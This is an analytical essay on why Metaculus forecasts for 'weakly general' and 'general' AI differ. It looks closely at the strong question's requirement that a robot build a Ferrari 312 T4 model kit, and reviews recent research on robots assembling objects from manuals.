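# How much of the gap between weak and strong AGI forecasts comes from the robotics requirement?

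## What do the two questions ask, and how far apart are their forecasts?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of a human mind, rather than one built for a single job such as playing chess or reading handwriting. There is no standard test for it, and people disagree about what would count, so forecasters have to pick concrete achievements to stand in for AGI and predict when those will happen.

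Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, hosts both questions. Anyone can sign up and submit predictions, and the platform scores people on their accuracy, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains. For a question about a date, each forecaster enters a curve showing how likely they think each period is, and Metaculus merges the curves into one. The community median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening, according to the merged curve. The lower and upper quartiles are the dates for 25% and 75%, so half of the probability lies between them.

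Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the platform, wrote the first AGI question, which opened in January 2020 and is now about the first "weakly general" AI system (the weak question). Matthew Barnett wrote the second, which opened in August 2020 and is about the first "general" AI system (the strong question). The strong question's median has been three to about twelve years later than the weak question's at every reading below. One of the strong question's tests involves a robot building a model car, while none of the weak question's tests involves a robot. The two questions also differ in nearly everything else, so the gap may not be only the time forecasters expect robotics to lag behind.

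### Four tests against four other tests

An early text of the weak question survives in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). The strong question's text appears in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market that resolves by the same criteria. Side by side, in those older wordings:

| | Weak question | Strong question |
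|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test with text, images and audio files |
| Language or knowledge | 90% or more on Winogrande or a comparable test | MMLU: 90% on average and at least 75% in every subject |
| Problem-solving | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, working from images of the exam pages | 90% on the interview-level programming problems in APPS, first attempt only |
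| Acting in an environment | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 model, or the equivalent, from human-readable instructions |
| Human yardstick | Easy for "a typical college-educated human" | Possible for "at least some humans" |

In a Turing test, judges converse with a hidden person and a hidden machine and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest of this kind, and its silver medal was reserved for a program that could fool the judges through text alone. In Barnett's adversarial Turing test, the judges have two hours and are told to ask difficult questions, chosen to favour the human participants and unmask the machine.

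Winogrande tests whether a system can use common knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Dan Hendrycks and colleagues made both MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to abstract algebra, and APPS, a collection of programming problems graded by running the submitted code. For APPS, Barnett chose "top-1 strict" accuracy, which means the system gets one submission per problem and the code has to pass every check. *Montezuma's Revenge* is on the list because it was unusually hard for systems that learn by trial and error, since the player has to make many correct moves in a row before scoring any points.

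No test appears in both columns, so the two questions differ in more than the robotics requirement. The conversation tests are the most similar, but Barnett's version in the strong question is much harder. Barnett also dropped the video game from that question, so a system could satisfy it without playing *Montezuma's Revenge*. The wording therefore allows the strong question to resolve first, and the order of the two dates reflects the forecasters' judgement of the difficulty of all eight tests combined.

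The two questions use different human standards. Aguirre chose tasks that a typical graduate could do without much trouble, while Barnett chose tasks that some people can do, though hardly anyone could do them all. Few people could score 90% across 57 academic subjects, or solve nine in ten interview-level coding problems on the first try. Building a detailed model kit is probably the easiest item on Barnett's list for people. For machines the order of difficulty may well be reversed, which is part of why the gap between the forecasts is hard to interpret.

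Both questions require the system to be "unified" rather than a set of separate specialist programs. As evidence of this, Aguirre suggests that the system could explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress during the game. Barnett extends this to the model car, so the system should also be able to say how the assembly is going and identify the objects in front of it. A chatbot that passes the three cognitive clauses would not qualify if an unrelated factory robot built the car.

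The rules for settling the questions are looser than a reader of the tests might expect. A public demonstration settles either question, and so does a confident and credible statement from the developers that an existing system could meet the criteria. If people dispute a claim on the weak question, Aguirre and two AI experts vote on it. For the strong question, a similar committee is a separate, third way to settle it. Its car and conversation tests require only a single demonstration, or even a "sufficiently similar" one. Both questions use the date the system and its abilities first became public, even if the judgement that it qualified came later.

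A recurring complaint about both questions is that they aren't really about AGI. When a reader of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI after GPT-4, Erich Grunewald replied that the forecast was of the specific resolution criteria. He was surely right, and so the gap measures how much longer forecasters expect one list of achievements to take than the other. How well it reflects the difference between "weak" and "strong" intelligence in general depends on how well the lists represent them.

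### The medians since 2020

The weak question's median varied widely in its first couple of years. The Decoder puts it at about 2050 in early 2020, when about 20 people had forecast. By August 2020 it had fallen to 2032, according to a comment on Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022). Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) put it at 2036 in February 2021, with the middle 50% of the probability between 2029 and 2059. The median rose to 2047 by October 2021 and was back at 2036 by April 2022.

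Measuring the gap requires a reading from each question, and such pairs are available from late 2022 onwards. The 2022 pair comes from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* (Hadshar, 2023), which compares the two medians with the results of a separate forecasting tournament. The two 2023 pairs are from Leong and The Decoder. Later pairs come from stored copies of the Metaculus questions *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and from listings that show both questions together. Where a source gives only a month, the gap is calculated using the middle of that month.

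| Date of reading | Weak median | Strong median | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | about 12 |
| 24 March 2023 | about mid-2025 | about 2033 | about 8 |
| By 18 July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | 5.8 |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 4 April 2030 | 3.3 |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 | 5.2 |
| October 2025 | 27 September 2027 | May 2033 | 5.6 |
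| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 |
| Late February 2026 | 20 February 2028 | April 2033 | 5.1 |
| End of March 2026 | 27 February 2028 | August 2032 | 4.5 |
| Mid-2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3.2 |

The July 2023 row uses the date when the blog of Lifeboat, a futurist organisation, reposted The Decoder's article, so its figures may be somewhat older. The two rows before October 2025 that rely on stored copies pair a weak AGI forecast with a strong AGI forecast from a few weeks earlier or later, which probably introduces an error of a few months at most.

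The Decoder also gives figures for "a year ago", October 2042 for the weak question and mid-2057 for the strong one, which would make a gap of nearly 15 years. These are hard to reconcile with the weak medians reported by Leong (2036 in April 2022) and Hadshar (2028 in October 2022). The Decoder's comparison probably reached back further than a year, so it is not in the table.

The gap fell from about 12 years to a little over three by early 2025, rose to nearly six by that October, and was back to about three by mid-2026. In the later readings, the strong median nearly always accounted for most of the change. Between early 2025 and the end of October 2025, the weak median moved ten months later and the strong median more than three years later. Between then and mid-2026, the weak median moved about six weeks earlier and the strong median more than two and a half years earlier. Whatever moved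 forecasters in those periods mostly concerned something that is only in the strong question. The robotics clause is an obvious candidate, but the harder Turing test, MMLU and APPS are also only in the strong question.

The weak median has moved later as time has passed. On Metaculus, it was about 20 months away at the end of August 2025, two years away two months later, and still about two years away in February and March 2026. Two earlier median dates have passed without the question resolving, the mid-2025 one that Leong reported in March 2023 and the January 2026 one in The Decoder. One such miss is only weak evidence of a bad forecast, because an event with a 50% chance of happening by some date fails to happen by then half the time. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how long forecasters keep expecting the weak question to resolve soon.

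### How much the medians leave out

The median is one point on a wide curve, and the gap looks quite different at other points. The mid-2026 listing on Metaculus gives these quartiles:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak question | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |
| Strong question | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 |
| Difference | 1.5 years | 3.2 years | 7 years |

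The crowd expects a modest delay between the two if progress is fast and a long one if it is slow. The gap at the upper quartile is more than twice the gap at the median, which suggests that a sizeable group of forecasters expects at least one of the strong question's requirements to remain unmet well into the 2030s, or that each forecaster gives that outcome sizeable probability. The forecasts also overlap. The strong question's lower quartile falls a year and a half before the weak question's upper quartile, and the forecasts are consistent with both questions resolving in the same year.

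The two medians come from different, though probably overlapping, groups of forecasters. By mid-2026 about 1,800 people had answered the weak question and about 1,900 the strong one. Many presumably answered both, but the difference between the medians is still not the same as the delay a typical forecaster expects. The far tails also suggest that the two forecasts are only loosely consistent. In August 2025 the crowd gave the weak question a 2.3% chance of resolving after 2200 or not at all, while Metaculus showed only a 1.4% chance of the strong question resolving after 2199, even though the strong question has harder requirements.

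A third question in the same listing asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median answer in mid-2026 was 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the strong median. The same sum on the listing of 30 October 2025, from the page of Anthony Aguirre's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), puts superintelligence in July 2030, nearly three years before the strong question's June 2033. Adding medians this way is not strictly valid, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question by mid-2026. Still, the mismatch implies either that forecasters think a superintelligent system might be unable to get a model car built, or that they have not been checking their answers against each other. The first would strongly support robotics as the source of the gap, and the second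 would mean that the gap is partly noise.

The group of forecasters also changes. When the weak median moved six years earlier in April 2022, commenters under Leong's post pointed out that the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month. Basil Halperin asked whether the existing forecasters had changed their minds or new ones with earlier dates had joined. The public median doesn't show which. The shift came right after a burst of attention to new AI papers, so both probably happened.

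Metaculus's record on AI questions gives no reason to read these medians to the nearest month. In a comment on Leong's 2023 post, Vasco Grilo compiled the community's Brier scores, which measure error in probability forecasts, with lower scores being better. On AI questions the community scored 0.240 six months before resolution (21 questions) and 0.254 a year before (13 questions), about the same as the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. The sample is tiny and does not test forecasts of dates several years off. A change in the gap from 5.7 years to 3.2 is probably meaningful, but one from 5.6 to 5.7 is not.

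### Edits to the wording and the closing date

Some of the movement may have nothing to do with news about AI, because the questions have changed while people were forecasting them.

The weak question originally asked about the first "artificial general intelligence", and the phrase "weakly general" came later. In 2021, Astral Codex Ten still described it as the question on the "first AGI". The same four tests decide the question under either title, so in principle the new name changes nothing. But some forecasters respond to the title rather than the tests, and to them "weakly general" sounds like an easier target.

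Its mathematics clause has also become easier. The older text required the system's training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Modern language models are trained on huge amounts of web text, which very likely includes many more than ten, so a strict reader could have ruled out every leading model on that ground alone. The limit has since been removed, which should, if anything, make the weak median earlier and so widen the gap.

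The strong question's MMLU clause no longer requires at least 75% in every subject, only a 90% average. A system could now meet the clause while failing one of the 57 subjects. Dropping this requirement makes the strong question easier, which narrows the gap for a reason unrelated to robotics.

The last edit shortened the range of dates. In August 2025 the strong question was still due to close on 24 December 2199, and it now closes in 2080. This need not have moved the median, which stays the same if the probability forecasters had placed after 2080 is all counted as "later than 2080". In practice it might still have had an effect, since people shape their curves to the range they are shown, and a range that ends in 2080 may lead them to forecast earlier dates than one that ends in 2199.

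The shorter range was introduced after August 2025 and most of the recent narrowing came after October 2025, so the edit may explain some of it. If the edit had mainly trimmed the far end of the curve, the upper quartile should have moved proportionally much more than the lower quartile and median. On 30 October 2025 the strong question's lower quartile, median and upper quartile were about 3, 7.6 and 19.6 years ahead. In mid-2026 they were about 1.7, 4.3 and 10.2 years ahead, all a little over half the earlier distances. This rough check fits a general shift towards earlier dates better than a trimmed tail, though the edit may still have contributed.

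## What would a robot have to do to satisfy the clause?

Metaculus has edited several parts of the two questions, but apparently not the robotics clause. The copy of the strong question stored in March 2026 on Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has the same sentences about the model car as the older copy on Manifold. It also links to the assembly guides of DeAgostini, which sold the kit in instalments, so anyone can look up the task. The task's difficulty for a machine depends partly on a few phrases that Matthew Barnett left open to interpretation.

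### Reading the clause closely

Barnett asks for "general robotic capabilities, of the type" that can build the car. On a strict reading, building the car is only evidence of broader ability, so a robot that had practised this one kit for a year and could do nothing else would fail. On a loose reading, building the car is enough. His next sentence favours the loose reading because it makes one demonstration sufficient, but a moderator could still reject the single-kit robot based on the word "general". This is probably the most important ambiguity in the clause, because repeating a rehearsed sequence is far easier for a robot than opening an unfamiliar box and following the manual.

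The word "autonomously" excludes a person steering the arms by remote control, but it is less clear whether smaller kinds of help are allowed. Someone has to open the packets and put the parts within reach, and Barnett doesn't say whether that person may also sort the screws into labelled trays. Sorting would remove a good deal of this kit's difficulty.

The phrase "when equipped with appropriate actuators" makes the clause much easier to satisfy. Actuators are the parts of a robot that move, such as motors and grippers, and the phrase lets developers choose any body they like, so they don't need a humanoid. Two arms bolted to a workbench would do, one ending in tweezers and the other in a powered screwdriver. The phrase also suggests that Barnett was interested in the software and willing to assume the hardware. But somebody still has to build a suitable body before any demonstration, and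 good software can't make up for a gripper that can't hold a 3 mm screw.

The requirement for "human-readable instructions" keeps developers from programming in the position of every part. The kit's own guides consist mostly of photographs with circles and arrows, plus a sentence or two per step. A robot using them would have to cope with their mistakes. For example, Stage 92 in *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 10*, from Agora Models, which has sold the same kit more recently, covers the left side of the car but repeatedly calls it the right, and gives the wrong page number for the diagram. However, developers would not have to use these guides. A much longer plain-English manual describing every grip and angle would also be human-readable.

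Barnett sets no standard for "satisfactorily", and hobbyists are forgiving. One builder, spirot (2021), couldn't get all the play out of the suspension but still called the finished model "very nice, and pretty accurate" in *Deaugostini ( Centauria ) Ferrari 312T4*, a thread on a forum for Ferrari enthusiasts. Another member, David C, complained in the same thread about the kit's paint, decals and wavy bodywork, so even a perfectly assembled model would have visible flaws. A robot that put one sticker on crooked should pass. The clause also sets no time limit, so a robot could take a month.

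The clause also accepts "the equivalent of" the Ferrari 312 T4 kit. This flexibility is useful because the original may be hard to obtain. Scalemates' *Ferrari 312 T4 F1 1979* dates it to 2014, and Agora has advertised a special edition limited to 60 sets. It's less clear how different an equivalent can be. LEGO's *Ferrari Daytona SP3* is also a 1:8 scale Ferrari, with 3,778 pieces, over eight times as many as the 312 T4. But LEGO bricks are rigid and click together, while the 312 T4 has screws, glue and a lot of thin flexible tubing. Accepting the LEGO car would be generous, because it leaves out most of what makes the 312 T4 hard for a robot. Barnett also allows a "sufficiently similar demonstration", which might cover a robot that assembled a clock or wired a control panel instead.

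Finally, because one demonstration is enough, developers could fail at fifty builds, publish the fifty-first and satisfy the clause.

### One system for all four tests

Under the unified-system rule, the system that builds the car must also pass the cognitive clauses and be able to report on the assembly as it goes. Barnett adds that he wants to exclude a set of parts put together just for the test, not really to require introspection as a further skill.

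A single neural network that takes in text and camera images and outputs both words and movements would clearly qualify, but a chatbot paired with an unrelated robot would not. It is less clear whether a robot would qualify if a large language model reads the guide, picks the next step and passes it to a smaller network that moves the arms. Engineers have good reason to build robots this way, because large models respond slowly and a moving arm needs corrections many times a second.

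The language model in such a design could name the parts and describe how the build was going. Judges would have to decide whether the smaller network is one of the specialised "sub-systems" that Barnett wanted to exclude. Most would probably accept it, particularly if the same network could also do unrelated jobs such as folding laundry, because the ability to report on the work is the only concrete sign of unity that Barnett gives for the assembly.

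The rule also affects who can resolve the question. A robotics company might build the Ferrari perfectly with a model that is mediocre at programming. That would show the physical task was possible, but the strong question would stay open until someone showed that the same system, or a successor with both sets of abilities, could do everything on the list.

### Three ways to settle the question

Whichever of the three routes comes first settles the strong question, and only one of them involves anybody watching a robot.

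The first and most demanding route is a direct demonstration of one system "achieving ALL of the above criteria" (the capitals are Barnett's). A video of a robot finishing the car would not be enough if the same system had not taken the other three tests, or if viewers suspected that a hidden operator was helping.

The second route is a credible statement from the developers. A laboratory whose model had passed the cognitive clauses, and whose robots routinely assembled comparable products, could announce that its system was able to assemble the Ferrari kit. If Metaculus believed the statement, the question would resolve without a robot attempting the kit. But a company has little to gain from making claims about a hobby kit, so a capable system could exist for some time before its developer made such a statement.

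The third is the committee of Barnett and two AI experts he chooses, which decides by two votes out of three. It could accept indirect evidence, such as strong results on other assembly work, or watch a successful build and decide that the machine wasn't general. Barnett doesn't name a date or event that would require the committee to meet.

Such delays matter less than they might seem, because the question resolves to the date when the system and its abilities became public. If the committee decided in 2031 that a 2029 system qualified, the answer would be 2029, as long as the developers had described the relevant abilities in 2029. Forecasters therefore have to predict when the ability becomes public, which may be well before a robot finishes a car on camera.

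Some people think the whole strong AGI question is too lenient. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* see a 76% chance that the system that resolves the Metaculus question won't really be AGI. The market is tiny, and its creator was worried about all the tests together, so it is weak evidence about the robotics clause.

### What the kit contains

Agora Models' *1979 Ferrari 312 T4* lists about 450 parts for a finished car 55 cm long and weighing 2.65 kg. The body and chassis are die-cast metal, and many of the details are plastic. Agora recommends the kit for people aged 14 and over because of the small parts. Its twelve guides divide the work into 112 stages, with about 700 numbered steps. At least the first six stages are the same, in almost the same words, as those in Centauria's *Build the Ferrari* (2014), the older version from another seller that the strong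 question links to.

A robot might not need to complete all 112 stages. In Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 11*, the builder puts the bodywork on at stage 100, so a robot that stopped there would have built a complete car. The remaining stages, most of them in Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 12*, are for rain tyres, a different rear wing and stands for displaying the bodywork separately. Painting the parts to look worn is also optional.

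Neither Agora nor spirot gives a build time. David C writes in *LARGE SCALE MODEL BUILD THREAD. 1/12th, 1/8th scales* that most kits of this type are fairly simple and give him something to do in the winter months. If each step takes two to five minutes, 700 steps would take a person roughly 23 to 58 hours, plus time for glue and decals to dry. This rough estimate suggests about a week of full-time work, made up of very short actions.

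The kit includes about 230 screws, counting spares, and 54 of them come with Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 06*, which mostly covers the front suspension and steering. Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 02* lists 16 types, the smallest 1.7 mm in diameter and 3 mm long. Types J and N are both silver, round-headed, 2.3 mm in diameter and 5 mm long, and differ only in their threads, since one is for plastic and the other for metal. A person keeps them apart by leaving them in their bags, but a robot facing a mixed pile would have to see the difference in the threads.

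Packaging matters for other parts too. The engine has sets of six intake trumpets, small funnels that get slightly taller from the first to the sixth. Agora advises builders to tell them apart by the numbers printed on the blister pack. If a helper tipped them all into a tray, the robot would have to measure them.

The wiring and tubing are probably harder for a robot. The engine has twelve spark plug leads, each 80 or 100 mm long. The builder widens the end of each lead with a cocktail stick, going no deeper than 2 mm, and pushes on a cap. The lead then has to pass in front of the trumpets and under a flange to reach its own pin on the cylinder head. Twelve fuel lines follow in Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 03*, running along set routes through the same crowded space. Rigid parts keep their shape when gripped, but a thin tube bends with every touch, so the robot can't plan the whole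 movement in advance and has to keep watching the tube and adjusting.

Much of the work depends on feel. Agora warns against forcing a trumpet that won't go in, and suggests widening the hole with a file. Two stages later, joining the two halves of the engine takes "some force with your hands". Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 09* warns that tightening one of the suspension screws too far could damage a joint. Some knowledge isn't in the guides. The builder spirot found the wheels the hardest part because the rubber was so stiff, and needed force and heat to get the suspension screws to seat.

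Many of the kit's joints have a notch or a half-round pin, so the parts fit together in only one way. This helps a robot because it gets immediate feedback if it tries to fit one of these parts backwards, since the part won't go in.

### One stage, taken apart

Stage 2, in Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 01*, is one of the easier ones. The builder joins the front spoiler to the nose of the car with a bracket and two screws, in eight numbered steps. For a robot, each step contains several operations:

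| Operation | What it means in stage 2 |
|---|---|
| Find | Pick out the nose, the bracket, the spoiler from stage 1 and one screw of each of two types, and ignore the tyre that comes with them but isn't needed yet |
| Grasp | Hold the spoiler without damaging its decals, and pick up a screw 5 mm long |
| Reorient | Turn the spoiler upside down, and turn each screw so that it points into its hole |
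| Align | Bring a pin on the bracket over its hole in the spoiler, with the screw holes of both parts lined up |
| Insert | Push the pin in, and later slide the other end of the bracket into a shaped opening in the nose |
| Fasten | Seat the screwdriver in the screw head and turn until the screw is tight |
| Check | Confirm that the parts are firmly joined and look like the photograph |

Both screws are black and the same size, and differ only in head and thread. The robot would have to repeat nearly the whole sequence for each screw and each larger part. Stage 2 takes about 25 operations for three parts and two screws, counting every grasp, turn and check separately. If that were typical, the full kit would take well over 2,000 operations, though many would be as simple as picking up the nose of the car.

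### How small errors add up

Long sequences are hard for robots because small failure rates compound. Suppose the build had only 500 operations, or about one per part, and that the robot succeeded at each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of completing all 500 without a mistake would be *p*^500, which is 0.7% if *p* is 99% and 61% if *p* is 99.9%.

Now suppose the 99% robot notices every failure and tries once more. It goes wrong for good only if both attempts fail, which happens once in 10,000 operations (0.01 × 0.01). The chance of a clean build rises to 0.9999^500, or about 95%. The middle cases are also informative:

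| Success per operation | Failures noticed and retried once | Flawless build, 500 operations | Flawless build, 2,500 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | none | 0.7% | practically zero |
| 99% | half | 8% | practically zero |
| 99% | nine in ten | 58% | 7% |
| 99% | all | 95% | 78% |
| 99.9% | none | 61% | 8% |

A clumsy robot that catches and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes does about as well as one that makes a tenth as many and never checks, so error correction matters as much as dexterity. The reporting part of the unified-system rule therefore has some practical value, because a system that can accurately report which steps it has finished is already doing much of the checking.

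The calculation overestimates the robot's chances in some ways. A second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first, for instance because the hole is too tight or the screw head is worn. If retries worked only half the time, the 95% would fall to 8%. Some mistakes can't be retried at all. Agora advises against test-fitting the two halves of the right side panel away from the car, because pulling them apart again could damage them, and mistakes with glue and decals are also hard to undo. If 50 of the 500 operations allowed only one try, the 95% would fall to 58%. Other mistakes, such as swapping two fuel lines, may stay hidden until the robot has built several more layers on top, and fixing them would mean taking good work apart.

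In other ways the calculation is too harsh. Some errors, such as a missing hubcap, would still leave a satisfactory car. Developers also need only one success, so they can keep buying kits. At a 0.7% chance of success per attempt, they would need about 150 kits on average, which a determined company might just tolerate. At 61%, they would need fewer than two. With 2,500 operations and no checking, the 99% robot would need tens of billions of kits.

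## Can robots build things by following instructions?

Robots can build small objects by following instructions if people help. In 2025, two robot arms assembled an IKEA stool and an IKEA chair from the drawings in the manuals, but people had to push the joints together. None of the systems described here has followed instructions nearly as long as the Ferrari kit's 112 stages.

A person following an assembly manual looks at a drawing, finds the parts it shows, works out which goes on first and how to position it, attaches it, and compares the result with the drawing. Robotics researchers usually write separate software for each of these steps, and some of that software is much closer to working than the rest.

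### Turning pages into a plan

*Manual2Skill* (Tie, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that covers most of this route with real IKEA furniture. It starts with the manual pages and a photograph of the parts laid out in front of the robot. Object-recognition software numbers the parts in the photograph. The system then sends the photograph and the drawing of the finished item to GPT-4o, a vision-language model (one that takes in pictures as well as text), and asks what each numbered part is for. With one chair, GPT-4o identified part 2 as the seat frame. The system treats parts with the same name and role as interchangeable, so the robot can use either of two matching side frames.

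In a second request, GPT-4o lists the numbered parts to be joined on each page. The system turns this list into a tree, with single parts at the bottom, half-built pieces above them and the finished object at the top. The robot has to finish each half-built piece before attaching it to another one, but can otherwise choose its own order.

Tie and colleagues tested the trees on 102 IKEA items. For the 50 items with six parts or fewer, 62% of the trees were completely right. They left the other 52 items out of their main results because the AI models of the time worked well only on the smaller items. They also cropped the pages by hand because drawings of nails and people interfered with GPT-4o's analysis.

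The limit of six parts is less of an obstacle for the Ferrari than its 450 parts suggest, because they are spread over 112 stages, or about four per stage plus a couple of screws. The kit's packs follow the order of the guides, so a robot that used them one at a time would face a long series of small assembly tasks, most with no more parts than the furniture in this test. There is also some evidence that the reading method works beyond furniture. It produced a correct tree in all five attempts for each of a toy car axle, a model aircraft and a robotic arm, although the group drew the manuals for the axle and the aircraft itself.

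Small hardware is much harder to identify than a chair leg. One of the newest tests of this, *CAPER* (Xi, Li and colleagues, November 2026), used real manuals for 15 IKEA products, with 297 steps in all, none of which its AI model had seen in training. For each step the system had to name the operation, the exact part number of each screw or fitting, and the quantity. It got all three right in only 23% of steps. On part numbers alone it scored about 56% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong and missing answers. It produced no plan for five of the products, and their steps counted as failures. The vision-language model had only four billion parameters, so a leading model would probably do better.

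Xi and colleagues also added a simple check. Their software compares the number of each screw used in the whole plan with the number in the box. If the plan uses too many, the software drops the assignments with the lowest confidence. With this check, 10 of 12 plans stayed within what the box contains, compared with 7 of 12 without it. Accuracy on part numbers hardly changed, because deleting a wrong guess doesn't provide the right one. The check would also be weaker for the Ferrari, whose kit includes spare screws, so a robot could use a few J screws where N screws belong without running out.

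### Working out where each part goes

A plan that says "join parts 0 and 2" doesn't specify how they fit together. Manual2Skill uses a separate neural network to estimate each part's pose (its position and orientation) from the drawing and a 3D scan of the part. These poses are relative to the drawing's viewpoint, so the system measures the pose of one real part, calculates the shift and rotation from its estimated pose to its measured one, and applies the same change to the other estimated poses.

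The network placed 87% of chair parts correctly, but only 24% of lamp parts and 18% of table parts. Errors of up to about a centimetre counted as correct. That tolerance is far too loose for the Ferrari, whose smallest screws are 1.7 mm across.

*Manual2Skill++* (Tie, Sun and colleagues, October 2025), a follow-up from the same group, gets much closer by reading the connectors as well as the parts. The vision-language model first estimates how many dowels, screws or other joints a step needs and which parts they belong to. It then picks the exact pair of holes for each one. In one chair, for example, the side frame has 10 possible attachment points and the backrest has 6, and the model has to find the two pairs for the step's two dowels.

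Once the holes are paired, the pose follows from geometry. The software looks for the rotation *R* and shift *t* that make this sum, taken over all the connectors, as small as possible:

Σ ( |*R*·*a* + *t* − *b*|² + α·|*R*·*m* + *n*|² )

For each connector, *a* and *b* are the positions of the two holes, and *m* and *n* are the directions they face. The first term is zero when the holes meet, and the second is zero when they face each other squarely. α sets how much the directions count. Errors fell from centimetres to about a millimetre. On the group's own set of furniture, toys and machine parts, 94% of parts were placed correctly, compared with 25% for the original Manual2Skill.

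The geometry only helps if the pairs are right. The best version of the system, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, found every pair in 49% of 85 manual steps. GPT-4o reached 28% with the same method, and random guessing 2%, so the choice of general AI model made a large difference. Replacing one page of a manual with a blank lowered Gemini's result only to 41%, which suggests the system could tolerate some gaps in a guide. Wrong instructions, like the Ferrari stage that mixes up left and right, might do more damage than missing ones.

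To be this precise, the system needs an exact 3D model of every part, and people marked the attachment points on those models by hand. Doing this for 450 Ferrari parts would be tedious but possible. It might also break the rules, because marking every hole in advance comes close to programming in the positions that Barnett's "human-readable instructions" are meant to replace.

### Moving the parts and joining them

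Manual2Skill picks up parts using simple rules, such as gripping a stick in the middle. A standard planning program then searches for a collision-free path to the target. Partway along the path, the system measures the part's pose again and plans the last stretch from the new measurement. Human experts do the final insertion. Tie and colleagues left that step and screwing to future work because both depend heavily on touch.

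The group first tried the whole process in a simulator, moving the parts without a robot arm, and it built 29 of the 50 small items (58%). The most common cause of failure was a mistake in GPT-4o's tree. They then used two real arms on four products, with ten attempts at each:

| IKEA product | Steps completed, estimated poses | Steps completed, true poses supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Flisat stool | 60% | 72.5% |
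| Variera shelf | 80% | 85% |
| Sundvik chair | 68% | 80% |
| Knagglig box | 85% | 90% |

These are average shares of steps, so the share of finished objects may be lower. Even when given the true poses, the robot failed to complete 10% to 27.5% of the steps, mostly because the planner couldn't find a path around the arms and the half-built furniture, or because the robot had gripped a part badly. Reading the instructions better would therefore have fixed only part of the problem, even with people doing the insertions.

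In their follow-up, Tie and colleagues did simulate the joining, on an IKEA chair, a shoe shelf, a LEGO figure and a model plane, which needed between 8 and 22 connections each. Each test began with the part about 2 cm above its hole and up to a few millimetres off. The software searched for the hole in a grid pattern and used a force sensor to correct its aim. Between 74% and 82% of connections succeeded, depending on the object. At the chair's 77%, the robot would make all 22 connections without a failure about three times in a thousand. The simulated screws were easier than real ones, since the simulator left out detailed friction and a screw could turn and sink once it was lined up.

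*BRICKCRAFT* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University, has a robot join real Duplo bricks on a table. It starts from a digital design instead of a printed manual. Software takes the design apart virtually, one brick at a time, removing a brick only if the cameras could see it, the gripper could lift it straight up without hitting anything, and the rest would stay standing. Reversing that sequence gives the building order. Each step becomes an instruction about two bricks, such as "put this one on top of that one, shifted along by one stud", so a few learned skills can cover many different structures.

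The group's "situated manual" shows the robot which brick is meant. Before each placement, the software draws the structure as it should look at that point and lines up the drawing with the camera image. It then dims the image to a quarter of normal brightness, except for the gripped brick and the one it attaches to. The network that controls the arm gets this edited image, a close-up from the wrist camera, and readings of the force on the gripper. It learned from recorded human demonstrations, about 200 for each skill in the main test.

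In that test, the robot succeeded in 86.25% of 240 attempts to place a single brick on an existing structure. That figure isn't a success rate for whole builds. The trials covered three skills, with 16 structures for each skill and five attempts at each. Half of the 48 structures were new to the robot, and it did about as well on those as on the familiar ones. Two alternative methods, which gave the network a picture of the goal instead of the highlighted view, succeeded less than half the time.

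Force sensing mattered even for Duplo. In a smaller test, the success rate fell from 90% to 67.5% without it, because the gripper sometimes let go before the bricks had locked together. Lacking force sensing would presumably hurt a robot's performance much more on the Ferrari kit, where builders have to judge how hard to press or how far to turn a screw.

Yu and colleagues also tried seven longer builds, six times each. The structures on the *BrickCraft* project page include a pyramid, a staircase and a house. In each build, the robot completed over 80% of the steps on average, but the longer builds generally had fewer perfect runs because slightly loose bricks made later bricks harder to fit. People placed the first brick of each structure, and the rest started in known positions, sorted by shape and colour.

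### Skipping the manual

*Fabrica* (Tian, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) shows how much difficulty is left when a robot doesn't have to read instructions. Its two-armed robot is given exact computer models of the parts, including how they fit together in the finished object. Like BrickCraft, the software works out the assembly order by virtual disassembly. It also chooses which arm should hold the object, which should insert the next part, and where each should grip. Then it designs a tray with a moulded slot for each part, so the robot always finds the parts in the right place and at the right angle. This planning took three to ten minutes per object.

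For the insertions, the group trained a network in simulation by trial and error, rewarding it for moving the part closer to its goal. The software mathematically rotates each insertion into a straight push downwards, so the network doesn't have to learn sideways insertions separately.

The robot was tested on seven real objects with five to nine parts each, including a gamepad, a stool and a toy-like car with six parts. About 80% of the steps succeeded within three tries. Only about 15% of the complete builds succeeded without human help, while 81% succeeded with at most one intervention and 95% with at most two. A network trained on every object except the car did nearly as well, and built the car without help in two of three attempts. The version trained on the car's own parts never did, but with only three attempts each, the difference could easily be luck.

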